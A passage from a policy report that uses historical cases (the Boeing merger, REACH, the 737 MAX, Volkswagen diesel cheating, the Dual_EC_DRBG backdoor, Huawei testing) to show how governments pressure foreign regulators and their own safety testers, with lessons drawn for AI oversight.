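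Thailand equalised its cigarette taxes during the case and lifted the import ban four days after the date on the panel's report. Under the *Thailand Cigarettes Agreement* with the United States, it promised foreign manufacturers the same treatment as domestic ones. It kept its advertising ban, which GAO noted was still complete at the end of 1992.

The outcome in these cases depended mainly on whether a rule discriminated against foreign companies. All four countries dropped the barriers that singled out foreign cigarettes, and the Thai rules that applied to everyone survived. Thailand also had people ready to defend those rules. *Success Counteracting Tobacco Company Interference in Thailand* describes a long contest between the foreign companies and an alliance of health officials, private health groups and academics. But equal treatment didn't always end the pressure. According to *Tobacco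 Imperialism* (1992), an editorial in Multinational Monitor, a magazine hostile to the industry, the Trade Representative threatened Taiwan with sanctions over proposed tobacco controls several years after Taiwan had opened its market.

### Boeing and McDonnell Douglas

Under EU law, large companies need the European Commission's approval to merge if they do enough business in Europe, even when neither is European. Boeing and McDonnell Douglas, both American aircraft makers, easily met that test when Boeing agreed to buy its rival in December 1996.

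Boeing wanted McDonnell Douglas's idle factories to meet booming demand for jets. It also wanted to keep new 20-year contracts that made it the only supplier to American Airlines, Delta and Continental. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 30 July 1997* (1997) reports that Boeing already held 64% of the world market for large passenger jets, measured by the value of outstanding orders, and McDonnell Douglas another 6%. Europe's Airbus was the only other competitor. The Commission feared that the contracts would shut Airbus out, that suppliers would have to favour Boeing, and that military research paid for by the US government would subsidise Boeing's civil aircraft.

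The US Federal Trade Commission cleared the merger on 1 July 1997. Twelve days later, the US defence and justice departments told Brussels that a ban could damage US defence interests, and that forcing Boeing to sell the civil aircraft division would cost American jobs. President Clinton telephoned European leaders, and the House of Representatives passed a resolution condemning the EU's resistance. Clinton said publicly that "we have some options ourselves". Fox (1998), in *Antitrust Regulation Across National Borders*, took this to mean tariffs, perhaps on European planes.

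Moxon reported in FlightGlobal that experts from all 15 member states considered the Boeing merger incompatible with EU rules. Some governments had reservations, but according to the Business Standard, their antitrust experts twice unanimously backed the competition commissioner, Karel Van Miert. The Commission could have fined Boeing up to 10% of its revenue if the company had gone ahead with the merger after a ban.

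Boeing conceded the lesser points first and then the contracts. It agreed not to enforce the exclusivity terms in its contracts with the three airlines, and to sign no more exclusive deals for ten years unless a competitor offered one. It also agreed to license patents from government-funded research to rivals, and to run McDonnell Douglas's civil business as a separate legal entity for ten years. In its announcement, Boeing (1997) questioned whether its contracts with American customers were a matter for the Commission, but accepted the terms to get approval.

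The terms cost Boeing little. Diamond's *Boeing Salvages Merger Deal With Concessions* quoted Boeing's chief executive, Philip Condit, as expecting "minimal impact on the bottom line". The three airlines were still committed to buying large numbers of Boeing aircraft, even without exclusivity. The Commission also dropped an objection about fighter jets and didn't demand the sale of the civil division. It wrote that it had considered American interests, but also that nobody wanted to buy the division. It is therefore unclear from the record how much the threats achieved.

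The outcome depended largely on what Boeing stood to lose. Boeing forecast that European airlines would account for more than a quarter of world demand over the next decade. It could end the dispute by itself, giving up little, whatever the US government thought about the principle.

Fox adds a less cynical explanation, that regulators on both sides were applying their own laws in good faith. American regulators had to judge whether airlines would pay more. European regulators also had to judge whether a dominant company would gain an unfair advantage over its competitors. The Commission had earlier used similar reasoning to stop a French-Italian joint venture from buying the Canadian aircraft maker de Havilland, so it had blocked European champions too. The FTC called the argument for a national champion "almost certainly a delusion". It also found the exclusive contracts "potentially troubling",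 so the Commission's main demand matched a concern that American regulators already had. Fox's account explains the regulators' decisions well but not the president's phone calls.

### The European chemicals law

In February 2001 the European Commission proposed a system for the registration, evaluation and authorisation of chemicals, known as REACH. Companies that made or imported more than a tonne of a substance a year would have to register it and supply safety data. The EU could restrict or ban the most hazardous substances. The Commission estimated that the law could prevent between 2,200 and 4,300 cases of occupational cancer a year.

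The American chemical industry objected to the cost of testing and feared that customers would abandon products with hazardous ingredients. It preferred voluntary schemes that used data companies already had.

Much of what outsiders know about the pressure comes from *A Special Interest Case Study* (2004), a report by the Democratic minority staff of the House Committee on Government Reform. The staff wrote it in an election year and had an obvious motive to embarrass the Bush administration, but their evidence was the government's own cables and emails, which a small environmental group had obtained through freedom of information requests and from anonymous sources. Other documents, which *Multinational Monitor* described, show that officials and industry were already coordinating by June 2001.

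In March 2002 Secretary of State Colin Powell told 36 diplomatic posts outside the EU to raise the plan with their host governments. He warned in the cable that $8.8 billion in products were at risk. The figure came from a draft industry study, and the congressional staff found no sign that anyone in government had checked it. In 2003 a senior trade official "tasked" the industry with supplying "themes" for the government to use, and Powell repeated them at length in a second cable. Trade officials and lobbyists also exchanged emails about which European countries to target. One email urged the industry to "get to the Swedes and Finns and neutralize their environmental arguments".

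A home government's support for its companies seems to depend on who is in office and what is at stake. In 1998, when the industry wanted help against European limits on phthalates (chemicals that soften plastic), Vice President Al Gore refused and told the commerce and state departments to stay out. The same administration had threatened Europe over Boeing a year earlier.

The EU adopted REACH in a weaker form in 2006. The Commission's revised draft of October 2003 had exempted polymers from registration and reduced the data required for substances made in small amounts. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade association, claimed that its campaign and "a major intervention by the U.S. government" had won significant concessions. But trade associations have an incentive to exaggerate their influence to their members, and the leaders of Britain, France and Germany had also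 jointly asked the Commission to protect their industries' competitiveness. CorpWatch's *A tale of fear and lobbying* quoted Margot Wallström, then the environment commissioner, recalling that officials in Brussels "just didn't have the resources to respond" to the industry's lobbyists. It is unclear how much American pressure added to these other influences.

Even so, Heyen (2012) called REACH the world's most demanding chemicals regime up to that time. The size of the market helped. *Jumping the Pond* (Sachs 2009) explained that companies had to provide toxicity data to sell in a European market worth €537 billion a year. The requirements also applied to Europe's own large chemical industry, so Washington couldn't easily portray the law as protectionism.

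REACH also had supporters in America. European Sources Online's *US REACH-bashing gets short shrift from Congress* reported that a large group of American campaign organisations told the administration to stop using federal money against the law. When the cables became public, the EU's spokesman in Washington said they raised "very serious issues", according to the EU Commission Delegation's *EU Spokesman Anthony Gooch's on the Waxman Report* (2004).

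By 2009, Sachs saw the American response moving from conflict towards coordination. Large American firms were complying with REACH anyway, which weakened their objections to reform at home. The data they disclosed in Europe would also be available to American regulators. Congress strengthened the American chemicals law in 2016 but didn't copy the European one. This looks like the Brussels effect, but slower and less complete than in the simple version of the theory.

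The lobbying has continued for two decades. Opponents who fail to stop a law get another chance each time legislators reopen it, and the EU is now revising REACH. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted 93 meetings between the Commission and industry in 2025, against 14 with non-governmental organisations (Food Packaging Forum, *Analysis shows ongoing lobbying efforts from chemicals industry against REACH revision*, 2026).

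### Aircraft emissions

From January 2012, EU law required airlines to hand in an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emitted on flights to, from or within Europe. The duty covered the whole journey, so a flight from San Francisco to London needed allowances for emissions over Nevada and the Atlantic as well as Britain. Airlines received most of the allowances free and had to buy the rest.

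The scheme imposed the same duties on European and foreign airlines, but American carriers objected to paying Europe for emissions outside its airspace, and they expected the scheme to cost them more than $3 billion by 2020. They first challenged it in court and lost. In December 2011 the EU's Court of Justice held that the EU could set conditions for airlines that chose to use its airports without infringing other states' sovereignty.

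Governments then opposed the scheme themselves. In February 2012 China barred its airlines from joining without official permission. Later that month, more than 20 countries, including the United States, China, India, Russia and American allies such as Japan and South Korea, met in Moscow and agreed on a list of possible countermeasures. The US Congress worked on a law to let the transport secretary forbid American airlines to comply. An airline under such a ban could have faced a penalty in Europe for obeying its own government.

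Airbus said China was applying more direct pressure by holding up orders for the company's long-distance jets. In March, Airbus and several large European airlines wrote to the leaders of Britain, France, Germany and Spain, where Airbus builds its aircraft, and warned that the dispute was putting jobs at risk.

On 12 November 2012 the Commission proposed to suspend the charge for a year on flights between Europe and the rest of the world. The official reason was to give the United Nations' aviation agency time to agree on a worldwide system. Flights within Europe stayed in the scheme, whichever airline flew them. President Obama still signed the American law two weeks later.

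The UN agency did agree on a scheme in 2016, so the EU's defenders can say that a rule it never fully enforced still produced an international result, though a much weaker one. Airlines pay only for emissions above a baseline, and they can do so by buying offsets, which fund cuts elsewhere. The EU kept extending its one-year suspension, most recently to the end of 2026.

Two things seem to have decided this case. So many countries objected that Europe couldn't isolate any of them, and China threatened Airbus, whose owners and workers mattered to the governments that had passed the law. China could carry out that threat with little harm to itself because it could buy planes from Boeing instead. In the enforcement calculation, the retaliation fell on a few countries that had enough votes to stop the rest.

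### Data transfers across the Atlantic

European law lets companies send personal data to another country only if the data will be adequately protected there. American internet companies depend on such transfers because they process much of their European customers' data in the United States. In 2000 the European Commission accepted an arrangement called Safe Harbour, under which American companies promised to follow certain privacy principles.

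In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how the agency collected data from Microsoft, Google, Facebook and others. American law could compel the companies to hand over foreigners' messages and to keep quiet about it. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish data protection authority that Facebook couldn't protect European data under these conditions.

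The American government wanted the transfers to continue and didn't want foreign judges ruling on its intelligence agencies. It defended its safeguards in public and later argued in the Irish proceedings that they were adequate. In early 2012, after American lobbying, the European Commission removed a clause from its draft privacy law that was meant to stop companies from giving data to foreign authorities without European approval. The European Parliament restored a version of the clause after Snowden's disclosures.

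The Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbour in October 2015. The Commission and the United States negotiated a replacement, Privacy Shield, and the court struck that down too in July 2020. It found that American surveillance went further than was strictly necessary, and that Europeans had no effective way to challenge it before an independent court.

Despite these rulings, data kept flowing, mostly under standard contracts, although in 2023 the Irish regulator fined Facebook's parent company, Meta, €1.2 billion for relying on them. The same year the Commission approved a third agreement. This time President Biden had ordered the intelligence agencies to limit collection to what was necessary and proportionate, and had set up a special court for complaints. The EU's General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, upheld the new agreement in September 2025, and the challenger appealed.

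A host country's court, prompted by one persistent student, got the home government to change its surveillance rules. The change is fragile because it depends on an executive order that a later president can revoke. But Washington could not threaten the judges with tariffs, and the Commission could not overrule them.

This case is the clearest parallel to an AI company compelled to work for its government. The companies lost a legal basis for their European business because of what American law could force them to do. This also gave them a reason to oppose their own government's surveillance. In December 2013 Apple, Google, Microsoft, Facebook and several others jointly called for limits on government surveillance.

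### Why some rules survived

The cigarette case produced two quite different results, so the table lists them separately.

| Rule | What happened to it | Same duties for domestic firms? | Were the hosts united? | Who had the final say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian barriers to foreign cigarettes | Fell | No | No, each dealt with Washington alone | National governments, after a GATT ruling in Thailand's case |
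| Thai ban on cigarette advertising | Survived | Yes | Only one host | Thailand, with the GATT panel's approval |
| Conditions on the Boeing merger | Survived, at low cost to Boeing | Yes | Competition experts were, governments less so | European Commission |
| REACH | Survived, weakened | Yes | No, the largest states wanted a lighter law | EU governments and Parliament |
| Charge on long-distance flights | Suspended | Yes | Not after the threat to Airbus | EU governments and Parliament |
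| Limits on data transfers | Survived in court, while new deals kept data moving | Mostly | Parliament was tougher than the Commission | Court of Justice |

Treating foreign and domestic companies equally helps a rule survive but doesn't guarantee it. Every openly discriminatory rule in the table fell, but so did the flight charge, which treated all airlines alike. Equal duties remove the home government's best legal argument against a rule but don't reduce its power. They also give domestic companies a reason to join the opposition, as European chemical firms and airlines did.

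Market size explains these outcomes less well than the Brussels effect might suggest. The EU's market was roughly the same size when it beat Boeing, when it diluted REACH and when it gave up charging long-distance flights. A large market gives a regulator power over a company that wants to sell there, but less power over a government that can punish another industry. Boeing needed permission from Brussels and could get it by amending three contracts. China had nothing to gain from the flight charge and could punish Airbus, which needed sales in China.

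Unity among governments matters most when they have to vote. The Commission could decide the Boeing case itself after hearing the national experts, but it could keep the flight charge only with continued support from the countries that build Airbus planes.

Courts protected some rules much better than others. The Court of Justice upheld the flight charge, but politicians suspended it within a year, as they can with any ordinary law. The data rulings were harder to get around because the court based them on fundamental rights, which no trade deal or ordinary statute can override. The EU AI Act is ordinary legislation, like the flight charge, but its enforcement is more like the Boeing case, because the Commission decides whether to fine a company. A home government that wants to weaken the Act may therefore do better by pressing legislators to change it than by contesting individual fines.

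Domestic allies also seem to have made a difference. Thai health groups defended the advertising ban, and a single complainant started the data cases. Environmental groups supported the flight charge, but it was opposed by an industry with many more jobs to offer. Six outcomes are too few to establish the relative importance of five or more explanations, but they are enough to rule out simple claims, such as that a big market always wins or that threats always work.

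### The East India Company and United Fruit

Writers who worry about the power of AI companies often compare them with the English East India Company or the United Fruit Company. The comparisons contain some truth, but they don't fit relations between allies very well.

The East India Company received a royal charter in 1600 that gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia. It won control of Bengal by force in 1757 and collected the province's taxes from 1765. By the early nineteenth century it had an army of around 200,000 men. It had become the government in much of India, so it didn't need to lobby against a host country's rules. No AI company holds territory or commands troops, and none could take over an allied country's tax system.

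United Fruit, an American banana company, was the largest landowner in Guatemala. In 1952 the Guatemalan government began to redistribute uncultivated land, including much of the company's. The government offered compensation based on the low value the company had declared for tax, and the US State Department demanded many times more. In June 1954 the CIA helped overthrow the government, and its successor returned the land.

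The Guatemalan case resembles the five disputes in that a company with friends in Washington described its own commercial problem as a danger to the nation, much as the chemical industry supplied the themes for Powell's cable. But Guatemala was small and poor, sold most of its exports to the United States and could not retaliate. European governments have courts that American companies must obey, industries that America depends on, and voters who may reward them for standing firm. No one threatened force in any of the five disputes. The worst threats were tariffs, cancelled purchases and instructions to disobey the host country's law.

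Washington's motive in Guatemala is also less clear than the comparison implies. It feared Communist influence in the government, and historians still disagree about how much United Fruit mattered. A government whose actions abroad benefit a company may also still act against that company at home. Days after the coup, the US Justice Department brought an antitrust case against United Fruit, and the company later agreed to give up part of its business.

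The East India Company is more useful as a warning to the home country, because Britain let it acquire powers that belonged to a state and then needed 85 years to take them back. Parliament had to bail the company out in 1773 and imposed some supervision in return. It tightened supervision in 1784 and gradually removed the trading monopolies, but the Crown took over the government of India only in 1858, after a huge rebellion.

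## Historical cases: safety testers whose government also promoted the industry

In the disputes over cigarettes, chemicals and aircraft emissions, governments pressured foreign regulators. A government that wants an industry to succeed can also pressure its own safety testers, and other countries suffer if they rely on the results.

In four of the five cases below, the testers' government also promoted the industry. The fifth is a British centre, funded by the Chinese company Huawei, that examined Huawei's equipment. Much of the evidence comes from official inquiries. Governments usually order these after something has gone badly wrong, so they are useful for learning how testers fail but not for estimating how often.

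### The Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954 the US Congress opened nuclear technology to private companies. It told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which already ran the nuclear weapons programme, both to encourage a civilian industry and to protect the public from its hazards. Walker (2000) explains in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999* that the country had no urgent need for nuclear electricity. Officials hurried mainly because they feared falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union in what one commissioner called a "nuclear power race".

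The AEC took safety seriously. Its staff wrote careful radiation rules, and a panel of outside experts reviewed each proposed reactor. But with so little experience of operating reactors, officials had to rely on judgment, and they were more willing to assume that engineers would solve the safety problems than that companies would build the reactors.

In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder, an experimental type of reactor, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The outside experts told the AEC privately that there was too little information to be confident the reactor could run there without endangering the public. During the review, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, let slip to Congress that he planned to attend the ground-breaking ceremony. Another commissioner revealed the experts' warning the next day. The AEC refused to give the governor of Michigan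 a copy of the warning and offered one to Congress only in confidence.

The AEC granted the construction permit in August by three votes to one, on condition that the company settle the safety questions before running the reactor. A commissioner in the majority admitted that the agency wouldn't ordinarily do this, but argued that waiting "might delay a very important program". Ten years later a loose piece of metal blocked the reactor's coolant and some of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

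Congress responded in 1957 by requiring the AEC to publish the experts' reports and hold public hearings. The AEC disliked these reforms but accepted them because the same bill gave the industry government-backed accident insurance. Congressional staff had also considered a separate safety agency but decided against it, mainly because it would have struggled to recruit qualified people.

A worse failure came in 1971. Reactors had become so large that a melting core might breach the containment building, so safety depended on emergency cooling. At a test site in Idaho, researchers heated a nine-inch model core, let its cooling water escape through a break and injected emergency coolant. About 90% of the emergency coolant ran out through the same break without reaching the core.

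The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the result was worrying but not conclusive. The AEC tried to keep the result from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw the agency. Utilities wanted faster licensing, and its chairman was asking President Nixon to support breeder reactors. The AEC issued temporary cooling rules before its task force had finished studying the problem. When the test results came out, the agency had to hold hearings that lasted 135 days. The final rules differed only modestly from the temporary ones, which suggests that the secrecy did more damage than problems with the engineering.

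The AEC's budget favored developing reactors over regulating them. According to the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), regulation received $9 million, or 3.8%, of the $239 million that the AEC spent on developing and regulating civilian reactors in 1969. Regulation's share had risen to 14% by 1974, but the committee still called the regulatory division "weak and undernourished". The regulators also had no safety research of their own and depended on research that the development side managed.

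### After the split

On 11 October 1974, President Ford signed the law that broke up the AEC (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety, and a different agency took over development. One reason for the split was public distrust. Another was that Nixon, facing an energy crisis, had wanted an agency that could license reactors faster.

In March 1979, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. The Kemeny Commission's *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* found the NRC "so preoccupied with the licensing of plants" that it had not put safety first. Shortly before the accident, the NRC's principal inspector had completed an inspection by reading the utility's records and interviewing staff, without examining any equipment. Another inspector had spent five months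 trying to interest colleagues in a similar operator error at an Ohio plant, and reached two NRC commissioners only a week before the accident. The Kemeny Commission concluded that some of the "old promotional philosophy" had survived the split.

The NRC inherited its staff, habits and workload from the AEC, which helps explain why so little changed in four years. But the split did give the NRC the final say on safety, as Walker notes, so officials with reactors to promote could no longer easily override it.

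Promotion has since returned to the NRC's duties. The White House's May 2025 executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, states that the agency's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety", and presents this as the wish of Congress. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop a 50-year-old rule that radiation exposure must be "as low as reasonably achievable", while keeping the maximum doses. ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation...* (2026) quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying the change only removes ambiguity. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, warned that parts of it could raise permitted doses in some cases.

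The change may be reasonable on technical grounds. Justin Friedman, a nuclear energy consultant, called the old rule a "moving target", and the industry's trade association said companies would keep doses low anyway. But outsiders now have to judge the proposal knowing that the president wants to quadruple nuclear power, partly to supply AI data centres. Nieh told an energy conference that "independence does not mean isolation" and that growing demand for electricity required faster licensing (Acharya, 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*).

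### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) once had a dual mandate too. Congress removed its duty to promote aviation in 1996, after a crash in Florida killed 110 people. The FAA still relied heavily on the manufacturers it oversaw, and for decades had authorised their employees to check designs on its behalf. At Boeing, a few dozen FAA staff supervised the unit of about 1,500 people that did this work.

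Boeing was losing orders to a new Airbus model and wanted to offer a competing plane, the 737 MAX, quickly. It also promised airlines that pilots of the older 737 could fly the MAX without expensive simulator training. The MAX included software called MCAS that could push the nose down based on data from a single sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development without making sure the responsible FAA officials understood the change, and it persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

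The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that a Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed less than five months later, killing 157. In both cases a faulty sensor reading had triggered MCAS. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet without a fix. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

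The main official inquiry was the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). It is a partisan document, written by the Democratic majority's staff, but its criticisms of delegation broadly match those of an international panel of aviation authorities. According to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, the committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own experts and "sided with Boeing on design issues". Much as in the breeder reactor case, specialists saw problems, but people with a schedule to protect made the decisions.

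Other countries had mostly accepted the FAA's work. Under aviation safety agreements, a regulator can approve a foreign aircraft by concentrating on a few selected issues and trusting the home regulator on the rest. This avoids much duplicated work, but it meant that Europe's approval of the MAX provided little independent evidence about MCAS. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approved the plane less than three weeks after the FAA.

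That trust collapsed within three days of the Ethiopian crash on 10 March 2019. China and Indonesia grounded the MAX on 11 March. Singapore, Australia, Britain and several other European countries did the same on 12 March, and EASA then grounded it across the EU. The FAA still maintained that it had no basis for grounding the aircraft, and pointed out that no foreign authority had supplied data to justify doing so. Canada grounded the MAX on 13 March, citing satellite tracking that showed similarities between the two crashes. The United States followed a few hours later, citing similar data and evidence from the crash site.

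Grounding the Boeing 737 MAX for a week, even if it had proved safe, would have done far less harm than a third crash. The FAA could fairly say that the first countries to ground it acted before they knew what had caused the first two crashes. China was also in a trade dispute with Washington, and Europe is home to Airbus, so both may have had other motives.

EASA told the FAA in April 2019 that it would approve Boeing's changes itself rather than simply accept American approval. It would also review the design more broadly and wait until crews had adequate training and investigators understood both accidents. It cleared the MAX in January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA. The two regulators largely agreed by then, but EASA let pilots silence a distracting false alarm and got Boeing to promise an additional source of data for the flight controls. If EASA had wanted to protect Airbus, it could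 have delayed its approval much longer.

### Diesel cars

European carmakers could choose which member state's authority approved a new model, and approval in one country was valid in all. An authority that became strict could therefore lose business to another country without making any car cleaner. The carmaker also paid a private laboratory to run the tests, sometimes on the carmaker's own premises.

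Germany's authority answered to a transport ministry that was close to the car industry, the country's largest, and the German government defended that industry abroad. In 2013 the government held up an EU deal on carbon dioxide limits for cars until it won a delay. Mary Nichols, then head of California's air regulator, recalled Chancellor Angela Merkel complaining to her in 2010 that the state's strict limits on nitrogen oxides were hurting German carmakers.

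Volkswagen had installed software that turned the emission controls fully on when it recognised an official test and turned them down on the road. The European Parliament's *Inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (2017) found that officials in Brussels and national capitals had known for more than a decade that diesel cars emitted far more on the road than in the laboratory. It also found that no national authority had looked for cheating software and that they had all run only the standard tests, according to the Lithuanian news site L24. Gerben-Jan Gerbrandy, one of the two members who led the inquiry, blamed "undue delays in decision-making, negligence and maladministration", EUbusiness reported.

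The discovery came from a small American study. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, wanted to show Europe that diesel cars could meet strict limits, and hired engineers at West Virginia University to test three German cars in California, two of them Volkswagens. Both Volkswagens passed in the laboratory. The engineers then drove the cars on ordinary roads with portable analysers on board. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and the other up to 20 times.

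The engineers published their results in 2014, and Volkswagen blamed technical faults for over a year. It confessed in September 2015, after American regulators threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 models. The US government's case covered about 590,000 vehicles, as European Sources Online notes, out of about 11 million worldwide. American owners could sell their cars back to the company, while most European owners at first got only a repair.

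American regulators had already pursued American companies for the same offence as Volkswagen's, which suggests that they were not tough on Volkswagen just because it was foreign. In 1998 several makers of truck engines, including Caterpillar and Cummins, agreed to a settlement worth about $1 billion over software that weakened emission controls on the motorway. The regulators missed Volkswagen's cheating for six years, but in 2015 they had outside evidence and the power to keep new cars off the market.

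Within Europe, Germany became much stricter with other countries' cars. In 2016 it accused Fiat of using illegal software, but the Italian government insisted that its own tests showed nothing wrong. The European Commission opened legal proceedings against Germany, Britain and others for failing to penalise Volkswagen. Since 2020 the Commission has been able to test cars itself, order recalls across the EU and fine carmakers up to €30,000 per car.

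### A random-number standard

Encryption needs random numbers that nobody else can predict. In 2006 NIST, the agency that now houses CAISI, published a standard with four methods for generating them. The National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American communications and spies on foreign ones, had promoted one of the four, called Dual_EC_DRBG. It was slow and its output was slightly biased, so engineers had little reason to use it.

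The method uses two published points on a mathematical curve, *P* and *Q*. At each step, the generator multiplies both points by a secret number, *s*. The horizontal coordinate of *sP* becomes the next secret number, and most of the horizontal coordinate of *sQ* becomes the output. Someone who sees *sQ* can't work backwards to *s* in any practical amount of time.

But suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which *P = dQ*. That person can multiply the output point by *d*:

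*d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP*

This gives the next secret number, and with it every later output. The generator leaves out 16 bits of each output, but that leaves at most 65,536 possibilities, which a computer can try very quickly.

The NSA had supplied the points without showing how it chose them. Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson described the danger publicly in 2007, but NIST left the method in the standard for years. In 2013 the *New York Times* reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had engineered the weakness. The evidence is circumstantial because nobody has publicly produced *d*, but it was strong enough for NIST to advise against the method within days and later withdraw it. Reuters also reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the method the default in a widely used product. RSA denied knowingly weakening its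 products.

In 2014, a committee of outside experts reviewed NIST's work and advised it to hire more cryptographers and be ready to reject the NSA's advice. The law required NIST to consult the NSA, but NIST had too few cryptographers to challenge what it heard. Depending on colleagues who knew more than it did and had another purpose was enough to put NIST in this position, even without favouring an industry or sharing the NSA's aims.

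Others also used the planted weakness. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper disclosed unauthorised code in its firewalls, and researchers found that intruders had replaced the point *Q* with one of their own.

The distrust spread to newer NSA designs. The agency proposed two compact ciphers, Simon and Speck, to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Experts from several countries, including allies such as Germany and Japan, objected. The NSA withdrew the weaker versions in 2017, and ISO's encryption experts rejected the rest in 2018. Cryptographers had found no serious flaw, but many objected that the NSA had not fully explained its design choices, an omission they might have forgiven before 2013. A different ISO group accepted both ciphers for use in radio tags.

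### The British centre that tested Huawei

British telephone companies began buying Huawei's equipment in large amounts in the mid-2000s because it was cheap and good. In 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Banbury where security-cleared British staff could examine its hardware and source code. Huawei owned the centre and paid its staff, and Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, supervised the work.

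In 2013 a parliamentary committee objected that a company shouldn't employ the people who checked it. After its own review, the government kept the funding arrangement because taxpayers would otherwise have had to pay, but gave GCHQ the lead in senior appointments. From 2014 an oversight board, chaired by a GCHQ official with a Huawei executive as deputy, published annual reports, and auditors checked each year that the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters.

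The board became more critical over time, even though the arrangement looked prone to capture. After several favourable reports, it wrote in 2018 that it could give only "limited assurance" that the risks were under control, and it was harsher in 2019. In one product the centre found 70 full copies of four different versions of the same encryption library, some of them old and vulnerable. More fundamentally, the centre could not reliably show that the source code it examined was the code running in British networks. The board attributed the defects to poor engineering and did not blame the Chinese state.

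Several things protected the centre. GCHQ could judge the findings itself, the board published them, and Huawei needed British approval to reassure customers elsewhere. Britain also had no large telecoms manufacturer of its own to favour, so it had little reason to exaggerate the defects, and its telecoms operators had a financial reason to play them down.

The government used the findings to limit Huawei's role. In January 2020 it excluded the company from the most sensitive parts of the 5G network and capped its share of the rest at 35%. In May the United States cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology. British officials concluded that they could no longer vouch for equipment with unfamiliar replacement parts. In July the government banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and ordered them to remove their existing equipment by the end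 of 2027.

American pressure is hard to separate from the technical argument, because American sanctions created the technical problem. The United States had also threatened to share less intelligence with allies that used Huawei, and many Conservative members of Parliament wanted a ban. Britain had learned a great deal about Huawei's products from a decade of testing, but the sanctions made much of that knowledge obsolete.

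China meanwhile pressured countries considering restrictions. In December 2019 its ambassador to Germany warned that excluding Huawei would have consequences, and mentioned German car sales in China. Recordings from the same year suggest that another Chinese ambassador had linked a trade deal with the Faroe Islands to a contract for Huawei, although the Chinese embassy denied any threat. After Sweden banned Huawei in 2020, the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson lost much of its share of Chinese 5G contracts, even though its chief executive had opposed the ban. As in the Airbus case, China could punish a company for a rule the company had not made.

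### How the testers lost their independence

Removing an agency's duty to promote its industry did less than reformers hoped. The FAA had lost that duty more than 20 years before the 737 MAX crashes, and the NRC had never had one when the Three Mile Island accident happened. Both agencies were still under pressure from deadlines, budgets and managers who saw delay as a failure. A clear mandate does help, because staff who object can point to it. But the reforms with the most visible effects were more specific. After 1957 the AEC had to publish its experts' reviews of new reactors, and after 1974 the nuclear regulators had their own research programme.

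All five testers depended on information from someone with an interest in the result. This is hard to avoid, because nobody knows a new reactor or aircraft as well as its designers. The dependence became dangerous when testers could not check what they were told. The NRC's inspector read the utility's records, and the German authority relied on a test that the car's software could detect. The West Virginia engineers did better on a small budget because they took their own measurements in conditions that Volkswagen did not control.

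Who pays a tester is a less certain guide to how strict it will be. European carmakers paid testers who were lenient with them, but Huawei also paid for the centre that exposed its failings. The results probably differed because carmakers could switch to another tester and Huawei couldn't. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat gives better evidence on this point than these two cases.

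### Foreign regulators as a second check

Outsiders uncovered or stopped several of these failures after the responsible tester had missed or tolerated them. American regulators forced Volkswagen to confess, and foreign governments grounded the MAX before the FAA did. The outsider can also be domestic. In 1969 the state of Minnesota limited one nuclear plant's radioactive releases to about 3% of what the AEC allowed. Two years later the AEC proposed tightening its own limits by a factor of about 100, partly to reassure the public.

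A second regulator adds little if it relies on the first one's evidence. EASA's 2017 approval of the 737 MAX mostly repeated the FAA's. EASA's later review was an independent check because its own staff examined the design. A second regulator also needs the legal power to act alone. The European Commission could see that diesel cars polluted heavily on the road, but until 2020 only national authorities could test the cars and order recalls.

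Foreign regulators are also biased, as the quarrel between Germany and Italy over Fiat shows. Some bias is tolerable if countries are biased in different directions, because each then has a reason to look for problems the other would rather overlook. This check fails when one government can punish another for looking. Nobody threatened serious retaliation for grounding the MAX, and the United States was too powerful for Germany to bully over Volkswagen. A smaller ally testing an American AI model might be more vulnerable to retaliation.

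Repeating the whole certification of every aircraft in every country would have been expensive and would have delayed new models, including some that were safer than the ones they replaced. A sensible compromise is for the second regulator to examine the most dangerous parts itself and accept the first regulator's findings on the rest, as long as it chooses those parts without the manufacturer's help.

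### Trust after the scandal

Trust came back slowly and unevenly. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023, more than two years after the FAA had cleared it. Politics may explain part of that delay, but the FAA's record made it easier to justify. In the end, the German government's protection did its carmakers little good. Diesel cars fell from about half of new car sales in the EU in 2015 to about a fifth in 2021, partly because of the scandal and partly because of electric cars and city driving bans.

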